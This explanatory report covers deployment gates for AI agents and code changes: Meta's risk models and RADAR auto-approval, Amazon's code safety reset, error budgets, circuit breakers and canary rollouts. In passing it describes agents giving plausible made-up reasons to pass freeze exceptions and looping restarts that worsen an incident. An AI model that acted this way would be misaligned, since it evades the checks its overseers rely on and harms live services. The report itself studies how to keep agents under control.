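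A person deciding whether to release a held-back change needs to know why it was judged risky. Liu and colleagues report that engineers want this explanation and tend to distrust a score alone. The researchers tried highlighting the two blocks of code that the model had weighted most heavily. These blocks made up about a quarter of the changed lines and contained 54% of the lines that experts had blamed for real outages. A reviewer who read only these blocks would save time but miss nearly half of the faulty lines.

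### Prime Video's model for live events

Amazon's Prime Video freezes all changes while it broadcasts events such as American football and Premier League matches, although only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a model built to identify the changes likely to cause incidents from the changed code alone. Leaving out information about who wrote the change avoids privacy problems and allows the model to work on new projects that have no history.

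The data set contained 149 risky changes, taken from incident reports in which engineers had named the change responsible, and 2,831 safe changes, added to match the real proportion. Of the changes that the best model flagged, 92.6% were risky (its precision), and it found 78.8% of all the risky changes (its recall). In this data set, the model would flag about 127 of the 2,980 changes, including about 117 risky ones, and would miss the other 32 risky changes.

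Replacing the freeze with this model would therefore release about 96% of changes, and about 1.1% of those would cause an incident, compared with 5% without any control. The model looks like the better choice for an ordinary evening, but Prime Video might still prefer a full freeze for a final with millions of viewers, because a freeze releases no risky changes while it lasts.

The same model would be less precise at Meta, where risky changes are much rarer. It wrongly flags about 0.33% of safe changes. If only two changes in a thousand were risky, these false alarms would outnumber the correct ones, and precision would fall from 93% to about 32%. A team that wants to copy the approach needs to know how often its own changes cause incidents.

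Kurup and colleagues also gave a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, six examples and asked it to judge the changes directly. It found nearly as many of the risky changes (77.9%), but only 15.7% of the changes it flagged were risky. It would have sent about 740 changes to engineers instead of 127. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to test an agent's judgement of risk before relying on it.

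Prime Video had not yet tried the model on a live event. The researchers planned to run it first in shadow mode, where its predictions have no effect and engineers compare them with what happens. The figures may be optimistic because the tests divided the changes at random instead of by date, so the model could learn from later changes and then predict earlier ones. In the intended design, the model only flags changes for review, and an engineer makes the final decision.

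### RADAR: letting low-risk AI changes through

Meta now uses its risk score outside freezes too, to decide which changes need no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up, with thousands of changes waiting in some large groups. Changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase.

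Their system, RADAR, handles changes from people and from automated sources. One such source is RACER, a Meta agent that does routine coding jobs such as removing unused code. Each type of job has a runbook, a prepared set of instructions for the agent. A change from a RACER runbook goes through these steps:

1. RADAR checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents, and people must seldom have undone or rejected its changes. It must also have made a minimum number of changes, so that the record means something.
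2. It excludes code that other rules protect, such as code subject to financial controls, and runbooks that Meta has banned.
3. It compares the change's risk score with a threshold. By default, only the safest 20% of changes qualify. For runbooks on a list of trusted ones, the safest 50% do.
4. A language model reads the code. It must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
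5. An approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then enters the shared code.

A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. Each runbook also has a daily limit, set at 2,000 changes for the most trusted. The default threshold for human-written code is stricter, at the safest 5%, possibly because people's work is more varied than RACER's. Divisions can adjust these settings, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the language model's review.

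The 60-day rule works like an event-triggered freeze on a single source. After one incident, a runbook's changes need review, while other runbooks can still make changes without it. But a clean record is strong evidence only if it covers many changes. If a runbook's changes caused outages at the ordinary rate of two in a thousand, it would still have an 82% chance of making 100 changes without an incident. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 1,500 changes.

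RADAR has reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them without waiting for a human reviewer, handling up to 25,000 in a day. Compared with other changes, those RADAR has reviewed have a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Adams and colleagues relaxed a threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and saw no decline in safety.

RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they would have caused fewer incidents than average under any kind of review. These figures therefore don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. The earlier test by Abreu and colleagues suggests how large this selection effect could be. The half of changes that the language model rated safest contained 11.5% of the outages, about an eighth as many as the other half, before any review by RADAR. RADAR also excludes protected code and takes many of its changes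 from routine jobs, which should widen the gap.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that their figures are not causal estimates. We therefore don't know how much of the difference comes from selection. A fairer test would take changes that had passed all of RADAR's checks, send a random half to human reviewers anyway, and compare the incident rates of the two halves. The existing figures do show that Meta can find a large group of AI-written changes that rarely cause incidents.

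### Amazon's 90-day reset

In early March 2026, a fault on Amazon's shopping site left some customers unable to check out or see prices. More than 22,000 people reported problems, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon blamed a software deployment. Amazon responded to this and several other outages in its retail systems with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of its most important systems, according to NDTV, which cited internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

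The reset was a response to events, but it was milder than a freeze because changes could continue with more checks. Three months is too long to stop all work on 335 systems, so extra review was probably the only restriction Amazon could have kept up.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how far AI caused the problem. The newspaper saw a briefing note for a meeting about the outages on 10 March. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected a large part of the system, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from the note before the meeting, according to another Fortune article (2026).

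Amazon rejected much of this. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. The denial is compatible with the reset, which applied to important systems however engineers wrote the code.

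Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the incident records. But even by Amazon's account, a gate that applied extra scrutiny only to AI-written code would have missed the incident, because a person carried out the change. If the shop wants to restrict risky work during bad periods, it should base the restriction on what a change could damage, regardless of whether a person or an AI proposed it.

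### Backlogs and larger batches

Freezes delay useful work. Kurup and colleagues note that at Prime Video they hold up new features, leave changes piling up and force engineers to make special arrangements for urgent updates. This disruption is increasing as the number of live events grows.

The pile-up can also make the end of a freeze dangerous. Suppose the shop normally releases 20 changes a day and freezes for ten days, after which 200 are waiting. If each change has a 0.2% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is 4% on a normal day and 33% when all 200 are released together. If the risk of each change stays the same, the freeze only moves outages to the day it ends. That may still be worthwhile if the ten days included the shop's busiest week.

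A large batch is also harder to repair. When something breaks after a normal day's release, engineers have 20 changes to check, but after the freeze they have 200. If one change is faulty, rolling back the whole batch would also undo the 199 that work. Some faults arise only when two changes interact, and the number of possible pairs rises from 190 with 20 changes to 19,900 with 200. Nobody will have tested most of those pairs.

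The shop could release the backlog gradually instead. At 40 changes a day, with 20 new ones still arriving each day, it would need another ten days to catch up, so a ten-day freeze would delay work for twenty days in total.

Agents make the backlog worse because a freeze on deployment doesn't stop them from writing code. A single RACER runbook at its limit of 2,000 changes a day could produce 20,000 during a ten-day freeze. Many of these would be out of date by the time the freeze ended, because they were written for code that other waiting changes would alter. It makes sense to limit how many changes agents can queue during a freeze, or to have them redo their changes once it ends.

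### Urgent fixes and the outages of November 2026

The most serious objection to a freeze is that it can block the repair a failing system needs, so freezes normally allow exceptions. Abreu and colleagues explain that an engineer at Meta can choose from a set of standard reasons and ask a manager to let a change through.

Engineers use these exceptions often. Mockus and colleagues report that during a three-day restriction in July 2023, Meta held back 26% of changes at first. A third of those (8.8% of all changes) then went ahead because engineers gave reasons Meta had approved in advance. Engineers asked for special approval for another 1% and got it for 0.28%. About 17% of changes ended up waiting, and Meta had no major outages despite record traffic.

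This arrangement relies on engineers to give honest reasons and answer for them later. An agent can produce a plausible reason for any change in seconds, so a gate for agents should check the reason against something the agent did not write, such as an incident record that names the affected service or a published security warning for the software.

Even an urgent fix can do damage. In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States grounded flights, stopped cash machines and disrupted Microsoft's Outlook email and Apple's iCloud (AFP, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, 2026). Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly applied security patches to the bank outages and to an outage in an internal communications system at the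 National Security Agency.

AI models had been finding security flaws much faster than before, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patches. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said the people approving a patch see the recommendation but not the other systems it affects. These early explanations from officials and industry figures don't establish how much the AI tools, the patches or the old systems underneath are to blame.

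The pressure to hurry is often reasonable. Suppose the shop learns of a flaw that attackers have a 1% chance of using each day, and that a break-in would do as much harm as 100 hours of downtime. Waiting a day to test the patch then does as much harm, on average, as one hour of downtime. If skipping the tests raises the chance of a four-hour outage from 1% to 5%, it adds about ten minutes of downtime on average, so the shop should install the patch at once. If the daily chance of an attack were only 0.1%, waiting would do as much harm as six minutes of downtime, and testing first would be better.

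Skipping tests may be justified for each urgent patch but still make an outage very likely when there are many. If the shop installs 50 untested patches, each with a 5% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is 92%. With tested patches, it is about 40%. A gate that lets urgent fixes through during a freeze should therefore count them and send further ones to a person once the day's total passes a limit. It can also require a short set of tests for every fix. If those tests took an hour, the wait would add only about two and a half minutes of expected harm for a flaw with a 1% daily chance of attack.

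## How do error budgets and circuit breakers turn health into permission?

Error budgets and circuit breakers set restrictions from live readings, unlike Meta's freezes, where people choose in advance how strict to be. An error budget uses evidence from hours or days and can restrict an agent by degrees, while a circuit breaker reacts within seconds and either allows actions or stops them.

### Burn rate

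The burn rate measures how fast a service is using its error budget. It is the current error rate divided by the error rate the SLO permits. With an SLO of 99.9%, a service that fails 0.1% of its requests has a burn rate of 1 and uses a 30-day budget in exactly 30 days. At 1% errors, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. In a total outage, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

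A 30-day error budget covers 720 hours, so a burn rate of b that lasts w hours uses a share f = b × w / 720 of the budget. Rearranging this gives b = 720 × f / w, the burn rate that uses a share f in w hours. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling an engineer when a service has used 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. If it has used 10% in three days, a ticket for the next working day is enough.

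- 2% in 1 hour: 720 × 0.02 / 1 = 14.4
- 5% in 6 hours: 720 × 0.05 / 6 = 6
- 10% in 72 hours: 720 × 0.10 / 72 = 1

A single burn-rate threshold would miss problems just below it. In one of Google's examples, an alert set at a burn rate of 36 over one hour never fires for a service with a burn rate of 35, which uses up its entire error budget in 20.5 hours.

Google also pairs each window with one a twelfth as long, so the one-hour alert fires only if the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. Without the short window, the alert would keep firing for almost an hour after a total outage had ended. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* uses the same pairs of windows, so some teams can take these thresholds from their monitoring product.

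Google chose these numbers to decide when to call an engineer, but a gate can reuse them. The shop's agent might need approval for every change while the 14.4 alert is firing. Some services need different numbers. A service with a 90% SLO permits 10% errors, so even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10 and the 14.4 alert can never fire. If a service has a 99.9% SLO and gets ten requests an hour, one failed request uses 13.9% of its monthly budget, so a single dropped connection could stop the agent. For low-traffic services, Google suggests adding artificial requests or monitoring several related services as one, but warns that successful artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users.

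### When the budget runs out

In the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), if a game service has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and highest-priority bug fixes. The halt lasts until the service is back within its SLO. According to the policy, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting them removes the main source of new failures.

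A team whose own bug used up the error budget must work on reliability next, but it may carry on developing features if a company-wide network problem was the cause. Releases stop in both cases. The same rule makes sense for a gate, because the service's users experienced the same failures whoever caused them.

A halt of this kind can last far longer than the fault. The four-week budget for a 99.9% SLO is 40.3 minutes. If the shop has one 45-minute outage and no other errors, it stays over budget until the outage drops out of the four-week window, so the halt lasts 28 days. Google Cloud has described a milder policy, in which engineers block releases only if the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause. Under that policy, the shop could resume releases as soon as its engineers found the cause of the outage.

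### Autonomy that follows the budget

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a graded version for agents. It defines an agent's budget as B = (1 − SLO) × N, where N is the number of decisions the agent makes. An agent with a 99% SLO and 10,000 decisions a month may get 100 of them wrong. Its autonomy is a function of the remaining budget, a = g(B remaining), and the only condition on g is that a larger remaining budget never gives less autonomy. The agent gains scope while the budget is healthy and returns towards human review as the budget runs down. Once the budget is gone, the agent's scope can't expand.

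CASE leaves the choice of g to the operator. The shop could use these levels:

| Budget remaining | What the agent may do without approval |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | All routine changes |
| 20% to 50% | Changes that it can undo within minutes |
| Less than 20% | Investigate and propose |
| None | Investigate, and propose only repairs and security fixes |

Fixed levels ignore how much damage an action could do. Twenty per cent of the shop's monthly budget is 8.6 minutes of full outage, but the mistaken drain at the evening peak caused 20 minutes of outage, or 46% of the budget. The gate could require enough remaining budget to cover the worst plausible result of the action. A drain would then need 46%, while restarting one server out of fifty would need very little. The gate should also consider the burn rate, because a service with half its budget left will run out in 25 hours at a burn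 rate of 14.4.

Telukunta and colleagues don't report whether tying autonomy to an error budget reduced failures. They scored 35 publicly described agent deployments on their own five-level scale, where the top level requires autonomy that follows a live error budget, and all 35 were at the lowest level. This is weak evidence about budgets because the scale heavily penalises any missing control, and no deployment had documented controls on how agents affect one another. The scoring also treated undocumented practices as absent. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes limiting autonomy by cost and available human attention as well as by reliability, but it doesn't report test results either.

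### Whose failures should the budget count?

The CASE budget counts the agent's invented actions, policy violations and cost overruns along with ordinary failures. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, also counts an agent's failed tasks and policy violations, and trips a circuit breaker for that agent when the agent's budget runs out. The argument for this approach is that a service can look healthy while an agent approves a fraudulent transaction.

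In *Your Agent Acts Without Checking Your Error Budget*, Devineni proposes a gate that checks the error budgets of the services an action could affect. If less than 20% remains, the agent must hand the decision to a person. The gate also stops the agent from acting alone if it has recently passed more than 15% of its decisions to people, or if more than three requests are waiting for approval, since people who are behind may not catch a mistake in time. Devineni offers these numbers as starting points and recommends adjusting them while the gate runs without blocking anything.

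The shop needs to count both service failures and the agent's mistakes. Suppose a supplier's outage has used up the shop's error budget, but the agent has made no mistakes. If the gate counted only the agent's mistakes, the agent could keep making risky changes when the shop had no budget left for another outage. Now suppose the shop has been reliable all month, but the agent has been refunding the wrong customers. Each refund request succeeds, so the service's error rate stays normal, and only a count of the agent's mistakes would reveal the problem. The gate could keep a budget for each kind of failure and apply whichever allows less.

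The agent's budget is harder to maintain. Software can count failed requests immediately, but somebody may have to judge whether a refund was right, perhaps days later. The CASE formula also gives every wrong decision the same weight, so a ticket sent to the wrong team counts as much as a deleted database. An operator would probably want to weight wrong decisions by the harm they did.

### The three states of a circuit breaker

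A circuit breaker's terms come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. A closed breaker therefore allows actions and an open one stops them. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. Too many failures within a set period open it.
- **Open:** the breaker rejects every call immediately until a timer runs out.
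- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few trial calls through. A set number of successes in a row closes it, while any failure opens it again and restarts the timer.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example circuit breaker thresholds for services that agents depend on. The breaker opens when 50% of calls fail within 60 seconds or when five calls in a row time out, and it tries again every 30 seconds. Suppose the shop's agents together call the stock database once a second. Just after noon, the database begins to reject every call, and engineers repair it at 12:01:45. The shop requires three successful trials before it closes the breaker.

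| Time | State of the breaker | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Closed | Calls begin to fail |
| 12:00:30 | Open | Thirty of the last 60 calls have failed |
| 12:01:00 | Half-open, then open | A trial call fails |
| 12:01:30 | Half-open, then open | A trial call fails |
| 12:01:45 | Open | Engineers repair the database |
| 12:02:00 | Half-open | A trial call succeeds |
| 12:02:30 | Half-open | A second trial call succeeds |
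| 12:03:00 | Closed | A third trial call succeeds, and normal calls resume |

The failing database receives 32 calls instead of about 105, which leaves it more capacity to recover, but the agents have to wait 75 seconds after the repair before they can use the database normally. If the database had hung instead of rejecting calls, the five-timeout rule could have opened the breaker sooner, after ten seconds with one call at a time and a two-second limit on each.

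This breaker controls calls to the database, but the shop's gate can also use the breaker's state as a health signal. While the breaker is open, the gate could block agents from restarting any service that depends on the database. AWS recommends storing the state where every agent can read it, so that when one agent's calls fail, the others can see there is a problem.

A shared breaker can be too broad, however. Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for a database whose data is split across several independent machines. If the shop's stock records are spread evenly over four machines and one fails completely, only 25% of calls fail, so the breaker stays closed and calls still go to the failed machine. If three fail, the breaker opens and blocks calls to the working one too. A separate breaker for each machine avoids both errors. Microsoft also recommends letting an administrator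 open or close the breaker manually where recovery times vary widely, and Google has an emergency stop for its agents.

### Breakers that watch the agent

A breaker that counts failed calls won't stop an agent whose commands succeed but make matters worse. In an example from *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an agent repeatedly restarts an application that is failing because its database is broken, and the restarts worsen the incident. Every restart command succeeds, so an ordinary breaker would have no failures to count. The breaker in the paper's design would catch the loop because it counts failed repairs of the same object. The paper describes such loops as the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker, but it includes no measurements of how often they occur or how well the breaker works.

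A limit on the number of attempts can also stop a repair that is succeeding slowly, so some breakers check for progress instead. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a breaker that tripped on the third round if the identifiers reported by each failed attempt had not changed. For one class of failure, the identifier was the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. The breaker therefore stopped a steadily improving repair that was one missing dictionary key away from passing. The developers found the same flaw when they replayed two other recovery procedures. A breaker like this needs a measure that changes as the repair advances, such as the number of defects left.

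The breaker also needs to wait long enough for the measure to change. Suppose the shop's error rate, averaged over the past ten minutes, is 6%, and the agent fixes the fault completely. One minute later, the average is still 5.4%, only 10% lower. A breaker that required a 20% improvement within a minute would count the fix as a failure.

Some systems slow an agent down instead of stopping it. In *Wactorz* (2026), a system of agents that write and repair their own code, a supervisor restarts an agent that crashes. After repeated crashes, it waits minutes and then up to an hour between restarts, but it keeps trying. The designers reason that an outage in a dependency usually ends, whereas an agent that is no longer restarted stays down until somebody notices. The exception is code that fails to compile, which the system reports to the user because another restart can't fix it. Continuing to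 retry suits an agent whose restarts are harmless, but handing over to a person is safer if each attempt also restarts a live payment service.

### When may the agent start again?

Like changes in traffic, stopping an agent can make a gate open and close repeatedly, because the agent's own work adds to the load that the gate measures.

Elastic's *Circuit-Breaker configuration options* shows how separate thresholds for stopping and resuming can keep a breaker from switching on and off repeatedly. Elastic's "agent" collects performance data from a Java application and doesn't use an AI model. Its optional breaker stops collection when the processor has been more than 95% busy for at least a minute, and resumes it only after a minute below 80%. For memory, the thresholds are 95% and 75%. Either reading can stop collection, but both must fall below their lower thresholds before it resumes.

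Suppose other work keeps the processor 91% busy and the program adds six percentage points. With a single threshold of 95%, the program would stop at 97%, resume when the reading fell to 91%, and push it back to 97%, repeating the cycle every couple of minutes. If it stopped at 95% but resumed only below 80%, it would stay off until the other work decreased. The gap between the two thresholds must be larger than the load the agent adds. An AI agent that runs large test suites or searches through logs may add much more than six points, so the shop should measure that load before it sets the thresholds.

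Microsoft points out that a breaker that stays open too long will reject calls after the fault has gone, while one that retries too soon may keep switching between states. One solution is to wait a few seconds at first and extend the wait to minutes if trial calls keep failing.

Google's burn-rate alerts stop about five minutes after the errors do because of their short window. This keeps engineers from being called about a fault that has ended, but it may be too soon to let an agent make risky changes, since the fault could return. The shop could stop the agent when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows, then wait for the one-hour average to recover before letting it resume. After a severe outage, that would add nearly an hour to the wait.

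### Many agents resuming at once

Agents waiting for the same service can overload it when it returns. Google Cloud had this problem with its own software in June 2025, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. When Google's systems restarted after a fault, they overloaded the infrastructure they depended on. Clearing the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes, during which Google slowed the restarts and sent traffic elsewhere.

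Google said the service lacked randomised exponential backoff. With this method, each program waits a random time before retrying, and the range of possible times grows after every failure, typically by doubling. The randomness keeps programs that failed together from retrying at the same time.

A shared breaker makes a rush more likely, because every agent learns at the same moment that the breaker has closed. If 200 waiting agents each send five requests a second, a database that has just recovered receives 1,000 a second. If each agent instead picks a random starting time within the next ten minutes, one starts every three seconds on average. Each agent should also check the breaker again just before it starts, so that if the first 20 bring the database down, the other 180 will not add to the load.

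*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes another way to restore traffic gradually. Each tool has a weight based on live telemetry, and agents take the lowest-weight route to a result. An open breaker makes a tool's weight infinite, so agents avoid it. After a successful trial, the weight falls over several more successful calls, and traffic returns as it drops below the weights of the alternatives.

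### A sudden outage and a slow decline

The table shows how long each rule would take to stop the shop's agent in two kinds of failure. In the sudden outage, all requests start failing at once. In the slow decline, the error rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, perhaps because a database is filling up. Both examples assume steady traffic, no earlier errors, and a 99.9% SLO over 30 days.

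| Rule | Sudden outage | Budget used | Slow decline | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker: 50% errors in 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 1.2% | 500 days | All |
| Burn rate of 14.4 over 1 hour | 52 seconds | 2% | 14.4 days | All |
| Burn rate of 6 over 6 hours | 2 min 10 s | 5% | 6.1 days | 63% |
| Burn rate of 1 over 3 days | 4 min 19 s | 10% | 2.4 days | 10% |
| Halt when the budget runs out | 43 minutes | All | 7.7 days | All |

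In the sudden outage, the one-hour burn-rate threshold trips only 22 seconds after the breaker. A team that halts changes only when the budget runs out would let the agent keep acting for the first 43 minutes, long enough to do much more damage.

The breaker would not trip in the slow decline. The service misses its monthly target within eight days, while fewer than 1% of requests are failing, far below the breaker's 50% threshold. The three-day threshold works best here, although Google uses it only to open a ticket. A gate tied only to the alerts that call an engineer would leave the agent unrestricted until day six, after the service had used 63% of its error budget. The shop could narrow the agent's autonomy at the three-day threshold and stop it completely only at the faster thresholds.

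A breaker also keeps no record of past outages once it has closed. Five ten-minute outages in a month would use 116% of the shop's budget, yet the breaker would return to normal within minutes of each repair. Only the budget would show that the shop had no room left for another risky change.

A fault that affects a small group of customers can escape both rules for hours. If every request from 1% of the shop's customers fails, the overall error rate is about 1% and the burn rate is 10. The breaker never opens, and the burn rate never reaches the one-hour threshold. The six-hour threshold takes 3.6 hours to trip, and until then those customers can't use the shop. A separate breaker for each group of customers would open after 30 seconds, as long as the group made enough requests for a reliable error rate.

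## How does staged rollout let health decide how far a change goes?

Error budgets and circuit breakers determine whether an agent may act, while a staged rollout, also called progressive delivery, determines how much of the system its action may reach. The change goes first to one small part of the system, the canary, and spreads only while the canary stays healthy.

Staged rollout helps most when a change would break everything it touches. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding airlines and disrupting hospitals. If the update had first gone to 1% of those computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

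### The steps of a rollout

KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe the Service Health Checker, which every code and configuration change must pass on its way into Meta's live systems. A full rollout has these steps:

1. Meta tries the change on a test tier that imitates the live service. Simple services may skip this step.
2. The deployment system installs the change on a few live servers or in one small region.
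3. It waits for a set period, the bake time, while the servers handle real requests.
4. The health checker compares the changed servers with unchanged ones and returns a verdict.
5. If the change passes, it goes to a larger group and the wait and comparison begin again. If it fails, most deployment systems restore the previous version automatically, while others pause and call an engineer.

An agent's repairs can follow the same steps. If the online shop's agent wants to shorten a timeout on 300 servers, the gate could permit the change on three, wait, and then permit it on 30. The agent would not be allowed to change all 300 until the smaller groups had stayed healthy.

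In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, sending only 5% of traffic to a release that fails 20% of requests limits the rise in the overall error rate to one percentage point. A rise that small can look like ordinary noise, so the monitoring system has to report the canary's errors separately.

### Why compare with a control group?

The shop's error rate might normally be 0.05% at night and 0.3% at the evening peak, when the payment provider is slow. A gate with a fixed limit of 0.25% would reject every harmless change in the evening but accept a change that quadrupled errors at night. Comparing the canary with unchanged servers at the same time avoids both mistakes, because the slow payment provider affects both groups.

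Comparing the same servers before and after a change is less reliable. Google warns that a Monday release may be compared with a weekend, when people use the service differently. The period a metric covers matters too. If a 30-minute canary uses a count of errors over the past hour, it can fail because of errors from before it started.

The control group should differ from the canary only in the change itself. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen describe how CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, starts new servers for both groups, with the new version on the canary and the old version on the control. Servers that have just started can use memory and caches unusually, so comparing the canary with long-running servers could make the effects of a restart look like effects of the change.

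Comparing the canary with the other servers can still miss a fault that harms both groups. If a new version overloads a database that all the servers share, they all slow down together and the canary looks no worse than the rest. Google's Canary Analysis Service tests only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse", not whether it is healthy in absolute terms (ACM Queue, 2018). Google therefore recommends also checking absolute measures such as the SLO.

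### How many requests does a canary need?

Suppose the shop's normal error rate is 0.1% and the gate should detect a change that doubles it. The shop accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real doubling. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

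where p₁ is the normal error rate, p₂ is the raised one, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% error level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. At 3 a.m. the shop receives 1,000 requests per second, so a 1% canary gets ten per second and needs 39 minutes. Smaller effects take far longer to detect.

| Error rate after the change | Requests needed in each group | Time at 10 requests per second |
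|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,060 | Under 2 minutes |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 5 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 46 hours |

The formula is rough when it predicts only a few errors, as in the top two rows. For small samples, CloudKitchens uses Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on this approximation.

Widening the rollout in stages shortens the wait. Five minutes at 1% of traffic is enough to detect a rise to 0.5%. If the canary passes, the shop can widen it to 10%, with a control group of the same size, and detect a rise to 0.2% in four more minutes. The two stages take nine minutes instead of 39, and severe faults usually reach only 1% of requests. However, the second stage exposes ten times as many customers to any fault the first stage missed.

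As with anomaly detectors, each extra metric adds false alarms. Only half of the permitted 5% of false alarms point towards harm, so a single metric would roll back 2.5% of harmless changes. If any one of twelve independent metrics could trigger a rollback, 26% of harmless changes would be rolled back. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen metrics, starting with those that best reflect problems users would notice.

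### Why repeated checks mislead

The calculation assumes that the shop checks the result only once, after 23,500 requests. People and agents tend to check sooner, and stopping at the first convincing result makes errors in both directions more likely.

Stopping a rollout at the first bad result causes unnecessary rollbacks, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found that continuous checking raised the false-alarm rate to more than twice the intended level by 10,000 observations, and the rate approaches 100% if the test can run forever. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and tested the data after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, gave a false alarm in about 35% of runs.

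Widening a rollout at the first good result lets faulty changes through. Suppose a change doubles the shop's error rate to 0.2%. After one minute, each group has handled 600 requests, and there is a 49% chance that the canary has had no more errors than the control group. An agent that checked every minute and widened the rollout at the first such reading would release the change more often than not.

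Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. One simple method divides the permitted 5% among all possible looks, in proportion to 1/n² for the nth look. The first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the test runs.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a more efficient version at Netflix. It compares the whole distribution of a measurement, such as how long a film takes to start, because a change can make the longest waits worse without affecting the average. After 10,000 observations, its margin of error is 2.8 percentage points at the 5% level, compared with 1.4 for a method that allows only one look at the data. The Netflix method would need about four times as many observations to reach 1.4 points.

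In return, the test can stop as soon as the harm is clear. In one Netflix canary, it took 65 seconds to detect slower starts, and in another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on some devices. Netflix's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the test misses a fault.

At the 5% level, at least 95% of healthy releases would never trigger this stopping rule, so the test also needs a rule for passing. The developer chooses the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and the canary passes once the test rules out any larger difference. This is the safer rule for an agent's releases, because a canary with too little data cannot pass.

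### Results from Microsoft and Meta

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that had monitored rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud for more than 18 months. The system made an initial decision in about five minutes, using faults from the hour before and after each deployment. A slower analysis of 30 days of data took about three hours. Deployment time fell by more than half after Azure adopted Gandalf.

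In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software. Of the rollouts it blocked there, 92.4% were faulty. Microsoft reports that Gandalf caught 100% of bad rollouts, but this means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage.

For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, which appears to be the share of all roughly 1,200 decisions that were not misses. Recall normally means the share of bad rollouts caught, which here would be 37 out of 39, or 95%.

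People could override Gandalf, and in one case they were wrong to do so. A team was sure that the faults Gandalf had detected were unrelated to its update, so the release manager bypassed the block. Gandalf blocked the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that its update had caused the faults.

Meta's newer system has had more trouble with false alarms. KL and colleagues found that engineers stopped investigating checks that failed too often. Meta began labelling each verdict as right or wrong, using evidence such as whether a team retried the same change after a rollback. It also let teams replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Better default checks helped most, since most teams never changed the defaults.

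Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failures and broadly confirmed the 2.7% figure. The figure shows that the gate interrupts less harmless work, but not that it catches more faults, because looser checks would also produce fewer false alarms and Meta doesn't report what share of bad changes the checks miss.

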